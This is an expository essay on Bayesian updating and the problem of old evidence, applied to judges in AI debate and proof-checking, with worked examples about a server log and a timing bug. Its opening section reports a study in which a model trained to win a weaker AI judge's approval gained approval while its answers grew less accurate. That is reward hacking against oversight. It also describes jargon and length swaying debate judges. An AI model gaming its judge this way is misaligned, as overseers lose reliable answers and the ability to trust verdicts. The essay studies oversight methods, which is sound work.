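# How a bounded judge should update on arguments in AI debate and proof-checking

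## Why an argument without new facts is a problem for a Bayesian judge

People who build AI systems often cannot tell by looking whether a system's answers to hard tasks are right. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner.

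In much of a debate, the debaters point out what follows from a program or log file that the judge has already read. A good argument of this kind should be able to change the judge's mind. But under the Bayesian theory of belief, the standard account of how evidence should change opinions, it should change nothing, because an ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that its information supports. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980 in discussing how scientists reason, and philosophers have since called it the problem of old evidence.

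### Judges, debaters and provers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on a claim, which the paper treats as empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent to object.

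In proof-checking, a single prover supplies a proof or argument and a weaker verifier checks it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the AI model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published no paper for people to read because written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had run several Lean checkers over the code and found every step valid, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Such a checker needs no insight into number theory. Nobody made an observation at any stage, since the hypothesis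 already followed from the axioms before Alpöge began.

People use a judge weaker than the systems it judges mostly because they have no better one. Anyone with a reliable answer key would use that instead. People can judge some tasks that they cannot perform, but on harder tasks, as Irving and colleagues point out, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely at Google DeepMind, describes using a previous-generation model to judge the next one as a natural way for development to proceed. Humans overseeing slightly superhuman systems would be in a similar position.

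The weakness is still a liability. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems to win the approval of a weaker model acting as judge, approval kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer.

### Two debaters and a log file

Suppose a judge must decide whether a company's new software release has a timing bug (hypothesis H). The judge has read the server log, which shows three crashes at midnight (fact E). It has some other reason to suspect a timing bug, such as a change to the code that handles dates, and its confidence in H is 0.4. Nobody has yet connected the bug with the crashes. Then a debater uses the code and the job schedule, both of which the judge has had all along, to show that a release with this bug was bound to crash at midnight those three times.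 In other words, H entails E (proposition X).

If a different debater produces a log the judge has never seen, and it records the three midnight crashes, that debater has given the judge a new fact.

Debate experiments differ in whether the judge receives new facts. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page published alongside the paper, describes an early demonstration in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with pixels chosen by two opposed debaters. Every move in that game gave the judge a new fact. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, instead showed the judge the whole problem and a proposed answer, and added a critic. The critic might name an input on which a proposed program fails, but the judge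 could in principle have found that input from the program itself. Elasky et al. suggest that some of debate's earlier successes, in experiments where the judge could not see the source text, came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

Ordinary debates mix new facts with facts the judge already knew. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had forgotten. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, which the judge did not know.

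### The Bayesian rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and P(H) stands for the judge's credence in H. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains that the bets and other choices a person would make reveal their credences. Credences are coherent if no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Coherent credences obey the laws of probability.

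The judge's credence in H given E, which Bayesians write P(H | E), is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, the judge's new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same theorem has a form in terms of odds, which is often easier to use:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

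The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

The case of the debater with the unseen log is not puzzling for a Bayesian judge. The judge starts with odds on the bug of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. Since H entails E, P(E | H) is 1 for an ideal reasoner. If three such crashes had a probability of 0.2 without the bug, the likelihood ratio is 5. The new odds are then 10 to 3, and the judge's credence in the bug rises from 0.4 to about 0.77.

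The theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner is certain of every logical truth. A bet against a logical truth loses in every possible state of the world, so coherence seems to demand a credence of 1 in every such truth. By that standard, a mathematician who was 90% sure of the Riemann hypothesis in 2025 was irrational. Garber found this absurd, and wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

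### Glymour's argument

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, asked what the rule implies for a fact the reasoner already knows. His derivation, applied to the judge and the log it has read, is as follows.

1. The judge is certain of the crashes, so P(E) = 1.
2. Its credence in not-E is therefore 0, and so is its credence in "H and not-E". All of its credence in H sits on "H and E", which means P(H and E) = P(H).
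3. Dividing both sides by P(H) gives P(E | H) = 1.
4. Bayes' theorem now reads P(H | E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The judge's probability for H stays at 0.4. The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Eva and Hartmann (2020) note in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that when P(E) = 1, P(E | not-H) must also be 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds remain 2 to 3.

The derivation does not use the fact that H entails E, so P(E | H) is also 1 if H is replaced by any other hypothesis, such as one about the office coffee machine. Once the judge is certain of the crashes, its credences no longer distinguish hypotheses that explain the crashes from hypotheses unrelated to them.

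If the judge slightly doubts the log, conditioning on E still barely changes the judge's credence in H. Suppose the judge's credence is 0.99 in E and 0.4 in H, and H entails E. Then P(H | E) is 0.4 / 0.99, or about 0.404.

Glymour's cases came from the history of science, and the best known concerns Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the sun, shifts slowly, and Newtonian physics could not account for all of the shift. Urbain Le Verrier identified the discrepancy in 1859, Simon Newcomb recalculated it around 1890, and Eric Doolittle got almost the same value as Newcomb in 1912 by an entirely different method. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation, general relativity, implied the shift. Other physicists found the argument very forceful, and Glymour conjectures that without it the British would never have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition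 to test the theory. Nobody had observed anything new about Mercury, so by the four steps above, Einstein's derivation should not have changed anyone's confidence in his theory.

A defender of the theory can answer that an ideal Bayesian would never have this problem. Glymour thought this answer was beside the point, since Bayesians try to explain scientific argument by assuming that good scientists are at least roughly ideal. *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* (Pregel, 2023) argues that they are not even roughly ideal, since Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred system eighteen centuries before Copernicus showed that such a system explains well-known observations. A bounded judge must decide without being able to work out all the consequences of what it knows. The defence looks even weaker for such a judge, because the debate would be unnecessary if the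 judge could work them out.

The natural repair is to say that the judge learned X, not E. Glymour thought this was close to correct, though he doubted that plain entailment was the relation that matters. But a logically omniscient judge cannot learn X either, because it was certain of X from the start. Pregel repeats the calculation with X in place of E and, since P(X) = 1, gets P(H | X) = P(H). Garber's answer was to give up logical omniscience and let the reasoner be uncertain about X.

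On his diagnosis, the bounded judge's 0.4 does not yet reflect the fact that the bug entails the crashes. An omniscient judge would have seen this on reading the log, so its 0.4 would already reflect the entailment, and it would be right not to update when the debater spoke. Garber notes one case in which even an ordinary reasoner should not update: if someone devised H specifically to account for E, and knew from the start that it would, their initial credence in H already reflects the fit. That is why the judge in the example needs some reason to suspect the bug other than that it would explain the crashes.

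Glymour had a broader complaint that applies fairly well to debate. He wrote that Bayesians offer a theory of personal learning, when we want an explanation of argument. A speaker might sway listeners who respect his opinion, but then he could simply state the opinion without arguing for it. A debate judge has little reason to defer to either speaker, since each is trying to win. The judge should therefore update only on something it can check for itself, and X is a candidate.

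Refusing to update without new facts does protect a judge from empty rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as professional-sounding jargon or extra length. The evidence in the stories stayed the same, but verdicts shifted towards the side with the device by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The team had kept only devices that swayed at least one AI judge in advance, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about typical debates. The result does show that people changed their verdicts for bad reasons, without new facts. A strict Bayesian judge would have resisted these devices, but it would also have ignored a valid proof.

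### Changing one's mind now and citing the reason later

Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, distinguishes a dynamic and a static question within the problem. The dynamic question is how noticing the link between a hypothesis H and known evidence E can raise credence in H. The static question is why E still supports H once the link is familiar and no longer changes anyone's credence. For example, physicists no longer become more confident in general relativity when they think about Mercury's orbit, but they still cite the orbit as evidence for the theory, and they seem right to.

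A judge faces the dynamic question first. When the debater finishes walking through the code, the judge's credence in the crashes is already 1, and it must decide whether 0.4 is still the right credence in the bug. The static question comes up later, if someone reviewing the verdict asks what supported it. The judge will want to cite the crashes, although by then they make no difference to its credence in the bug.

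In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells gives a simple answer to the static question for facts that raised someone's credence when they were new. He treats confirmation as an event that happens once, so E remains evidence for a theory if learning E raised the person's credence in it. An awkward consequence is that the order in which someone learns the facts can matter. In his example, a person's credence in a theory is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 given E, 0.9 given another fact F, and 0.8 given both. For someone who learns E first, E raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7 and is evidence for the theory. For someone who learns F first, E lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8 and is evidence against the theory. Both people end up with the same facts and a credence of 0.8. Eells was not sure that this is a fault, but he also gives a version, suggested by Brian Skyrms, that doesn't depend on order. It compares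 the credence given all the evidence with the credence given all of it except E. Here those are 0.8 and 0.9, so E counts against the theory whichever fact came first. The choice of definition matters in practice for a judge, because under Eells's first definition the reasons on record could depend on which debater spoke first.

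## Learning that a hypothesis entails what is already known

In 1983 Garber proposed that a reasoner can learn X, the proposition that H entails E, the way it learns anything else. Before the debater speaks, the judge is unsure whether a release with this bug was bound to crash at midnight. When the debater shows that it was, the judge conditionalizes on X, as it would on a new log. The main difficulty is showing that a judge can be unsure of X and still be coherent.

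### Two ways to learn a logical fact

On the conditionalization model, the usual rule applies to X:

new P(H) = old P(H | X)

The rival model, evolving probability, comes from the statistician I. J. Good. A reasoner who learns that H entails E sets its credence in E given H to 1, then adjusts its other credences until they are coherent again, or as nearly coherent as its grasp of logic permits. Coherence becomes a goal, and the theorems of probability describe only a reasoner who has finished inquiring. Garber disliked this consequence but thought Bayesians could learn to accept it. He rejected the model for three other reasons.

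One problem is that evolving probability gives too little guidance. Setting the log aside, suppose a judge has a credence of 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E", and then learns that H entails E. The two credences must now be equal. The judge could lower H to 0.3, raise "H and E" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Evolving probability permits all three, so it doesn't determine whether the discovery counts for or against H. Garber suspected that the model leaves out how strongly the reasoner already believed in the entailment.

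He also objected that the model has one rule for logic and another for observation, so a reasoner would conditionalize on a crash report but not on a proof. The reasoner could use evolving probability for both, but then it would lack guidance on ordinary evidence too.

The most serious problem with evolving probability is that it doesn't handle old evidence. The judge has read the log, so its credence in the crashes given the bug is already 1. Under the model, the judge should respond to the debater's demonstration by setting that credence to 1, so the demonstration doesn't change the judge's credences.

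### A language in which an entailment has no parts

Conditionalization works only if the judge starts out less than certain of X, which coherence seemed to forbid. Garber traced the demand for certainty to what he called global Bayesianism, which sees Bayesians as designing a scientific robot with one ideal language that can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. On this view, the possible states of the world are the complete and consistent descriptions in that language. A true entailment holds in all of them, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of it.

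Garber doubted that there is any such language, and he pointed out that people who use Bayesian methods in practice work without one. They enter only the few sentences that matter to their problem. He called this local Bayesianism and compared it to using a hand-held calculator. In the log-file case, the judge would enter H, E and X. The calculator treats X as a single symbol with no recorded connection to H or E. The judge still knows what X means, and it uses that knowledge outside the calculator to choose its starting credences and to decide whether the debater's demonstration has succeeded.

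Three sentences, each true or false, give eight possible states. Coherence now requires only that no series of bets lose in all eight. A bet against X wins in the four states where X is false, so a credence of 0.4 in X is coherent. The judge must still be certain of any sentence that is true in all eight states, such as "H or not-H". *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) describes the effect as making the entailment "invisible" to the Bayesian apparatus.

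A symbol without parts could mean anything, so Garber added a condition, which he labelled K*:

P(H and E and X) = P(H and X)

This gives zero credence to the state in which H and X are true and E is false. It is a version of modus ponens, the rule for inferring E from "H" and "H entails E". A judge that is certain of X is therefore also certain that H is not true without E. If a judge learns that H entails two contradictory claims, its credence in H drops to 0.

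Garber's theorem T2 proves that K* does not bring back logical omniscience, even though it constrains every pair of sentences in the language. At least one coherent assignment of credences satisfies K* for every pair and still gives every entailment sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except for sentences claiming that a tautology entails a contradiction.

T2 does not help with old evidence, because the reasoner in its proof is certain only of tautologies. Theorem T3 covers the judge's case. For any credences in H and X strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many assignments satisfy K*, give H and X those credences, make E certain, and raise the credence in H when the reasoner learns X. The exceptions are a few degenerate cases, such as a self-contradictory E.

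### From 0.4 to 0.75, or down to 0.25

The proof of T3 shows how to construct the judge's credences. Since the judge is certain of E, it gives credence to only four of the eight states. Suppose its credence is 0.4 in H and 0.4 in X. If it treated H and X as independent, its credence in "H and X" would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Garber starts with such products for all four states. He then takes 0.14 from each state in which only one of H and X is true, and adds 0.14 to each of the other two. The table shows the result, and the result of moving 0.06 in the opposite direction instead.

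| State | H and X unrelated | Garber's numbers | Shift reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and X | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| not-H and X | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| H and not-X | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| neither | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Credence in H before learning X | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Credence in H after learning X | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With Garber's numbers, P(X) is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and P(H | X) is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The judge becomes much more confident in the bug without learning any new fact about the server, which Glymour's derivation seemed to rule out. With the shift reversed, P(H) and P(X) are both still 0.4, but P(H | X) is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so the same demonstration makes the judge less confident.

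K* does not exclude the reversed numbers. Once E is certain, "H and X" and "H and E and X" have the same credence, so K* holds automatically. With both starting credences at 0.4, a suitable shift can produce any final credence in H from 0 to 1. T3 proves that learning X can raise the credence in H but, as Eells pointed out, not that it should. Garber himself explained in a note how to construct a case where the credence falls, and said he would not expect the discovery to support H if H were an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E were Kepler's laws.

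The reversed numbers can be reasonable. Suppose the company runs every release overnight before shipping it, and the judge knows that a failing disk could also have caused the crashes. A bug that was bound to crash the server at midnight would probably have shown up in testing, so learning X gives this judge a reason to think the release does not have the bug. Learning X raises the judge's probability for H exactly when the judge thought X more probable if H is true than if H is false, and Garber could find no illuminating general account of when that holds.

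To conditionalize on X, the judge must also already have a credence in H given X. Few judges do, and a judge may never have thought about X before the debate. Garber allows a reasoner to add a new hypothesis to its language at any time and extend its credences to cover it. A judge could add X in the same way, but if it does so after hearing the demonstration, it can choose whatever credences yield the verdict it now favours. It would do better to set its credence in H given X when the debater announces what they intend to show, by asking how confident it would be in the bug if they succeeded.

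### Why a refutation has a fixed effect

Now suppose the opposing debater goes through the code and shows that the bug makes the midnight job quit before it does anything, so that a release with the bug could not have crashed then. The judge has learned Z, the proposition that H entails not-E. K* applied to Z reads:

P(H and not-E and Z) = P(H and Z)

The judge is certain of the crashes, so the left side is 0. The right side must then be 0 too, so P(H | Z) = 0 as long as the judge gave Z some credence to begin with. Eells notes that this follows from K* and the certainty of E. It holds regardless of how confident the judge was in the bug or how it thought H and Z were related.

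So two judges who trust the same log must both give up H once they accept Z, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. If they accept X instead, one may become more confident in H and the other less. A judge that accepts that a hypothesis conflicts with an agreed fact must reject the hypothesis, whatever else it believes. When a debater shows that a hypothesis fits an agreed fact, the judge also has to consider how likely that fit would have been if the hypothesis were false.

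Learning that Z is false raises the judge's credence in H. Suppose its credence in Z was 0.2. All of its 0.4 credence in H lay in the remaining 0.8, where Z is false, so its credence in H rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. This update requires learning that H does not entail not-E, which an opponent's failed attempt to establish Z does not show.

The refutation is less conclusive if the judge has some doubt about the log. Suppose its credence in E is 0.95. H and Z can both be true only if E is false, so after learning Z the judge cannot be more confident in H than in not-E. If learning Z does not change the judge's credence in E, its credence in H can be at most 0.05.

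But the judge may respond to Z by doubting the log. Before it learned Z, its credence in "H and Z" could not exceed its credence in not-E, which was 0.05. Its credence in H after learning Z is therefore at most 0.05 / P(Z). If P(Z) was 0.5, the limit is 0.1. If P(Z) was 0.1, the limit is 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 the judge started with, so coherence and K* no longer require its credence in H to fall. To reach 0.5, the judge would have to decide that the log is as likely to be wrong as right. A debater who cannot fault the demonstration of Z can therefore still defend H by disputing the log. Garber's first theorem includes the limiting case, in which the credence in H given Z approaches 0 as the credence in not-E approaches 0.

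### How much logic the judge must already know

Garber's calculator requires the judge to be certain of every tautology in its language but allows doubt about other logical truths. Eells thought this was the wrong way to divide them. Some tautologies are so complex that hardly anyone would recognize them, yet the judge must be certain of them. The judge can doubt a truth as simple as "everything that crashes, crashes" if the calculator represents it as a single symbol. A richer local language would change which logical truths require certainty, but the division would be just as arbitrary.

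Eells also describes a case that is harder to accept. Let A be "the job ran and the disk was full", and let B be "the job ran". If the calculator holds these as compounds of simpler sentences, the judge must be certain that if A then B. Suppose that H and E have the same structure as A and B, but the calculator holds each as a single symbol. The judge may then have a credence of 0.4 in "H entails E". Yet a judge that saw the connection between A and B would hardly miss the same connection between H and E. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this "selective blindness".

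The oddity appears even with A and B alone, since the calculator lets the judge be certain of "if A then B" and unsure of "A entails B". Garber admitted that this looks like "a kind of informal contradiction". He replied that truth and validity are different, so a judge can be certain that a sentence is true without being certain that it is true by logic alone. Anyone who finds this strained can add a rule that the judge must be certain that A entails B whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of the local language. Garber thought the rule would do little damage, because the links between scientific hypotheses and their evidence seldom have such a simple form. Eells still asked how a reasoner could be certain of infinitely many tautologies except by seeing their structure, since it could hardly have learned them all from a trusted source.

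Knowing every tautology is a fairly mild demand on a debate judge. A language with three symbols has only eight states, and the judge can check any sentence in it against those eight. A judge who can do that could easily fail at the far harder task of working out whether a bug in thousands of lines of code entails three particular crashes. The arbitrariness is a more lasting problem, because the theory gives no rule for which entailments a given judge should have noticed for itself.

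Eells wanted the line to follow the complexity of the logical facts, or else to treat rationality as a matter of degree, but he had no measure of complexity to offer. He also rejected the philosopher Ian Hacking's proposal to require certainty only about what a reasoner actually knows. He objected that this standard would count people as rational as long as they were unaware of their own incoherence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical facts, credits Eells with revealing flaws in Garber's arguments and reports that the algorithm satisfies several of his other requirements.

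### Does X still mean that H entails E?

van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, imagines a stubborn Bayesian who insists that whenever a scientist's confidence rises, the scientist must have conditionalized on something. This Bayesian has no idea what the something is, so he gives it a name. If the name is X, he has the same symbol as Garber and no solution. Garber does better only if he can show that the proposition in question really is the entailment.

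In the calculator, only K* ties X to entailment, and many other propositions satisfy K*. One is "H and E", as Garber acknowledged in a note. He also suggested that X could stand for looser relations, such as E being a positive instance of H. Van Fraassen replies that these relations do not even satisfy K*. Suppose a gas has pressure 2, volume 4 and temperature 8/r. These readings are an instance of the law PV = rT, but the law does not entail them. It entails only that if the pressure is 2 and the volume is 4, then the temperature is 8/r.

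The obvious remedy is to add a second rule of inference, conditional proof. Roughly, if E holds in every case where H holds, then H entails E. To turn this into a condition on credences, van Fraassen takes the cases to be all the credences that the judge could come to have by learning more. Conditionalization never raises a credence from 0, so a judge that is certain of the crashes stays certain of them in every such case. E then holds in every case where H does, so the judge must be certain of X before the debater says anything.

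He generalizes this into a theorem. If X obeys both modus ponens and this form of conditional proof, the credence in X always equals the credence in the material conditional, "not both H and not-E".

1. By K*, the judge gives no credence to X being true while H is true and E is false. X therefore cannot be more probable than the material conditional.
2. Suppose the judge learns the material conditional. Its credence in "H and not-E" falls to 0 and stays there whatever it learns afterwards, so conditional proof makes X certain. X therefore cannot be less probable than the material conditional.

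A judge that has read the log is certain of E, so it is already certain of the material conditional. On this reading of X, the judge faces the problem of old evidence again. Avoiding the problem would require the cases to include credences that the judge might have had without the log, and van Fraassen saw no convincing way to specify those credences.

Garber has a good reply. This version of conditional proof leads to the principle that anyone certain of the material conditional must be certain of the entailment, which he had already considered and rejected. He pointed out that a person could be certain of "not both H and not-E" simply because they were certain that H is false, without having derived E from H. A judge that is certain of the conditional because it has read about the crashes has not derived E from H either.

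He can also say that the calculator was never supposed to give X its meaning. It doesn't give H one either, since no number in it makes H a claim about a timing bug. The judge supplies both meanings from outside. This reply seems adequate for a judge that can recognize a demonstration, but accepting it means accepting that the theorems establish less than they appear to. When E is certain, K* places no restriction on the four-state table, so the table would be the same if X were a sentence about the weather, and van Fraassen is right that his stubborn Bayesian could have produced it.

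### Can arithmetic support a claim about the world?

Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns "H entails E" into the arithmetical claim that a number with a certain property exists. If Garber is right, an arithmetical truth can therefore confirm general relativity, which Howson finds bizarre.

This seems less bizarre given what else the judge knows. A second judge whose log shows a quiet night would have credence 0 in E. By K*, its credence in "H and X" would also be 0, so learning X, the same arithmetical truth that raised the first judge's credence in the bug from 0.4 to 0.75, would lower the second judge's to 0. The judges react differently because they have observed different things, and each learns from X only how its own observations bear on H.

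Howson's other complaint is harder to answer. Einstein wrote that the motion of Mercury's orbit was itself an important confirmation of his theory, and almost all physicists have agreed. Garber wrote that in such cases the discovery that the theory entails the evidence, rather than the evidence itself, confirms the theory. Howson accepts that the discovery caused the rise in confidence, but denies that the discovery therefore confirmed the theory, because a drug might also cause someone to believe in general relativity without confirming it. He holds that Mercury's motion confirmed the theory, and calculates its support with probabilities that do not take that motion for granted.

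Garber can concede much of this. He meant his theory to answer what Sprenger calls the dynamic question, which is how confidence rises when someone notices the link. He assumed that the static question could be answered by some appeal to the credences people would have had without the evidence. A judge that follows him can say both that the demonstration changed its mind and that the crashes are evidence for the bug.

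The comparison with a drug points to a real danger in debate, where jargon and length also change people's verdicts. Conditionalization offers some protection because it requires the judge's new credence in the bug to equal its earlier credence in the bug given X. A change produced by a drug or by jargon would match that number only by luck.

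## When an explanation of known facts should raise credence

Garber's theorem does not settle when learning X, the proposition that H entails E, should raise a judge's credence in H. Several philosophers have looked for premises that guarantee an increase.

Any such premises must imply that X is more probable if H is true than if H is false, so they assume the conclusion in some form. They can still help if a judge finds it easier to tell whether the premises hold than to answer the original question.

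### Newton's tides and a theory of acupuncture

Jeffrey (1983) conjectured in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that when Newton formulated his theory of gravitation, he did not yet know many of the detailed facts about the tides. But Newton thought that a true theory of gravitation ought to explain those facts, whatever they were, and that a false one probably would not, so explaining them counted in the theory's favour. By contrast, if a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, people should trust the theory less. Nobody would expect this of a true theory of acupuncture, and the most likely reason is that the theory contradicts itself and so implies everything.

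Jeffrey turned this contrast into a theorem, with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore. Sprenger lists the theorem's premises as the philosopher John Earman formulated them. Z is the proposition that H entails that E is false.

- P(E) = 1.
- P(H), P(X) and P(Z) all lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- P(X and Z) = 0, so the judge is certain that H does not entail both E and its opposite.
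- K* holds for Z, so P(H | Z) = 0.
- The prediction premise: P(H | X or Z) ≥ P(H). If the judge learned only that H makes some definite prediction about E, and not whether the prediction is right, its credence in H would not fall.

This follows because P(H | X or Z) is a weighted average of P(H | X) and P(H | Z), and P(H | Z) is 0. If the average is at least P(H), then P(H | X) must be greater than P(H).

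In the log-file case, suppose the judge has credence 0.4 in H, 0.4 in X and 0.2 in Z. Suppose also that its credence in the bug would stay at 0.4 if it heard only that the bug settles what happens at midnight. Then P(H and X) is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and P(H | X) is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6.

Earman noticed that, under the prediction premise, a judge who thinks X and Z equally probable must at least double its credence in H on learning X, which is impossible if that credence is already above 0.5. But a judge with a credence of 0.8 in H can satisfy the premise as long as it thinks X at least four times as probable as Z, so Sprenger goes too far in concluding that the premise rules out theories that were rather probable to begin with. A judge who is confident in H and certain of E has good reason to expect that any prediction H makes about E will be correct.

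Sprenger's main objection is that Jeffrey confused a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. Newton was right to pursue a theory that would make a definite prediction about the tides. But a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be wrong, and Karl Popper argued that this makes such theories less probable. The proof supports Sprenger's objection, because a definite prediction exposes H to refutation by a fact the judge already accepts. The judge's credence in H will therefore hold steady only if the chance of a correct prediction offsets that risk, and the judge can hardly know whether it does without already having a view about P(H | X).

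Jeffrey stated the theorem as a conditional and did not claim that the prediction premise always holds. The premise fails for the theory of acupuncture, as it should, and also for the judge who knows that overnight testing would probably have caught a bug with a definite effect at midnight.

Jeffrey also proved, without the disputed premise, that P(H | X) is greater than P(H | X or Z) as long as the judge gives some credence to Z and some to H and X being true together. Suppose the judge who knows about the testing drops from 0.4 to 0.2 on hearing that the bug has some definite effect at midnight. If it then learns that the effect is the three crashes in the log, its credence rises to 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.3. The judge is still less confident than it was at the start, but more confident than when it knew only that H made some prediction about the facts.

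### Earman's two replacements

In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), Earman considered two substitutes for the prediction premise. One is that H is more credible if it entails E than if it makes no definite prediction about E:

P(H | X) > P(H | neither X nor Z)

This condition does guarantee a rise. P(H) is a weighted average of the credences in H given X, given Z and given neither. The credence given Z is 0, so the credence given X is the largest of the three and must exceed the average. Sprenger objects that the condition begs the question, and he is right that it gives a judge little help, because a judge who knows that a correct prediction would support H more than no prediction has already worked out nearly everything needed to conclude that credence should rise.

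Earman's other substitute is P(X or Z) = 1, meaning the judge is certain from the start that H makes a definite prediction about E. Sprenger traces this condition to Jeffrey's paper, where it appears in Lewis's version of the theorem. Since Z would refute H, the judge gives H credence only in cases where X is true, so P(H | X) = P(H) / P(X). If the judge's credence was 0.4 in the bug and 0.8 in X, its credence in the bug would rise to 0.5, and it would rise further if the judge had been less confident that the demonstration would succeed.

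Earman himself thought this too strong for science, where people discover the consequences of a theory gradually. Even Einstein's paper on Mercury gave an incomplete explanation, because he had not proved that his solution of the equations was the only one that fitted the conditions.

The assumption is more reasonable for a judge of computer programs. Suppose H is that a deterministic program has a specific bug, and the judge has the code and all the inputs. These determine whether a release with the bug crashes at those three times, and the judge can be sure of this before it knows whether the release does crash then. If H is only that there is some timing bug, the judge can't be sure, because some timing bugs would crash the server at midnight and others would do something else.

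### Adding the best rival

Jeffrey and Earman considered only how H relates to the evidence. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson also considered H's rivals. They let X mean that H adequately explains E, whether or not H entails E. They replaced Z with R, the proposition that the best rival to H adequately explains E.

Suppose the rival explanation to the timing bug is a failing disk. The judge assigns X and R a probability of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 0.25. The table shows the judge's credence in the bug for each combination.

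| | The disk explains the crashes (R) | The disk does not |
|---|---|---|
| The bug explains the crashes (X) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The bug does not | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Hartmann and Fitelson proposed four conditions, and these numbers satisfy all of them:

- H is more credible if only H explains E than if neither does (0.8 against 0.4).
- H is more credible if only H explains E than if only the rival does (0.8 against 0.1).
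- H is more credible if both explain E than if only the rival does (0.4 against 0.1).
- H is at least as credible if both explain E as if neither does (0.4 against 0.4).

Together they require every number in the top row to be at least as large as every number in the bottom row, with at most one tie. Learning X rules out the bottom row. If the judge gives every combination some probability, its credence in H must rise, however it divides the probability.

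The judge's starting credence is the average of the four numbers, 0.425. When the first debater shows that the bug explains the crashes, the credence rises to 0.6, the average of the top row. The opponent then shows that a failing disk explains them too, which leaves only the top left cell, and the credence falls to 0.4. After hearing two sound explanations, the judge is slightly less confident in the bug than at the start. If the opponent had spoken first, the credence would have fallen to 0.25 and then risen to 0.4.

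For every explanation, a judge should therefore ask whether the other answer explains the same facts. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to raise this question, but in a consultancy only the judge does. A consultancy judge who forgets to ask will stop at a credence of 0.6, while one who asks and learns that the disk cannot explain the crashes will move to 0.8.

How much X matters also depends on how easy the facts are to explain. Suppose the judge expects that either both explanations fit the log, because it is so vague, or neither does. It gives a probability of 0.45 to each of these cases and 0.05 to each case in which only one explanation fits. Its credence in the bug then starts at 0.405, and learning X raises it only to 0.44. The increase is small because the judge already suspects that if one side has an explanation, the other side will have one too.

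Eva and Hartmann point out that the four conditions do not guarantee that credence in H rises when the judge learns that H explains E and the rival does not. In the table, change the top left number to 0.9 and the top right to 0.45. All four conditions still hold, but the average is now 0.4625, so learning that only the bug explains the crashes would lower the judge's credence in H to 0.45. Eva and Hartmann rule out such cases by requiring H to be exactly as credible if both hypotheses explain E as if neither does. Learning X, not-R or both then raises the judge's credence in H.

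They justify the equality by saying that in both cases the evidence doesn't distinguish H from its rival. That seems right about the rival. But if neither hypothesis explains the crashes, something else probably does, and it may be an alternative to the bug. A judge could reasonably put the bottom right number below 0.4, which Hartmann and Fitelson's original condition allows.

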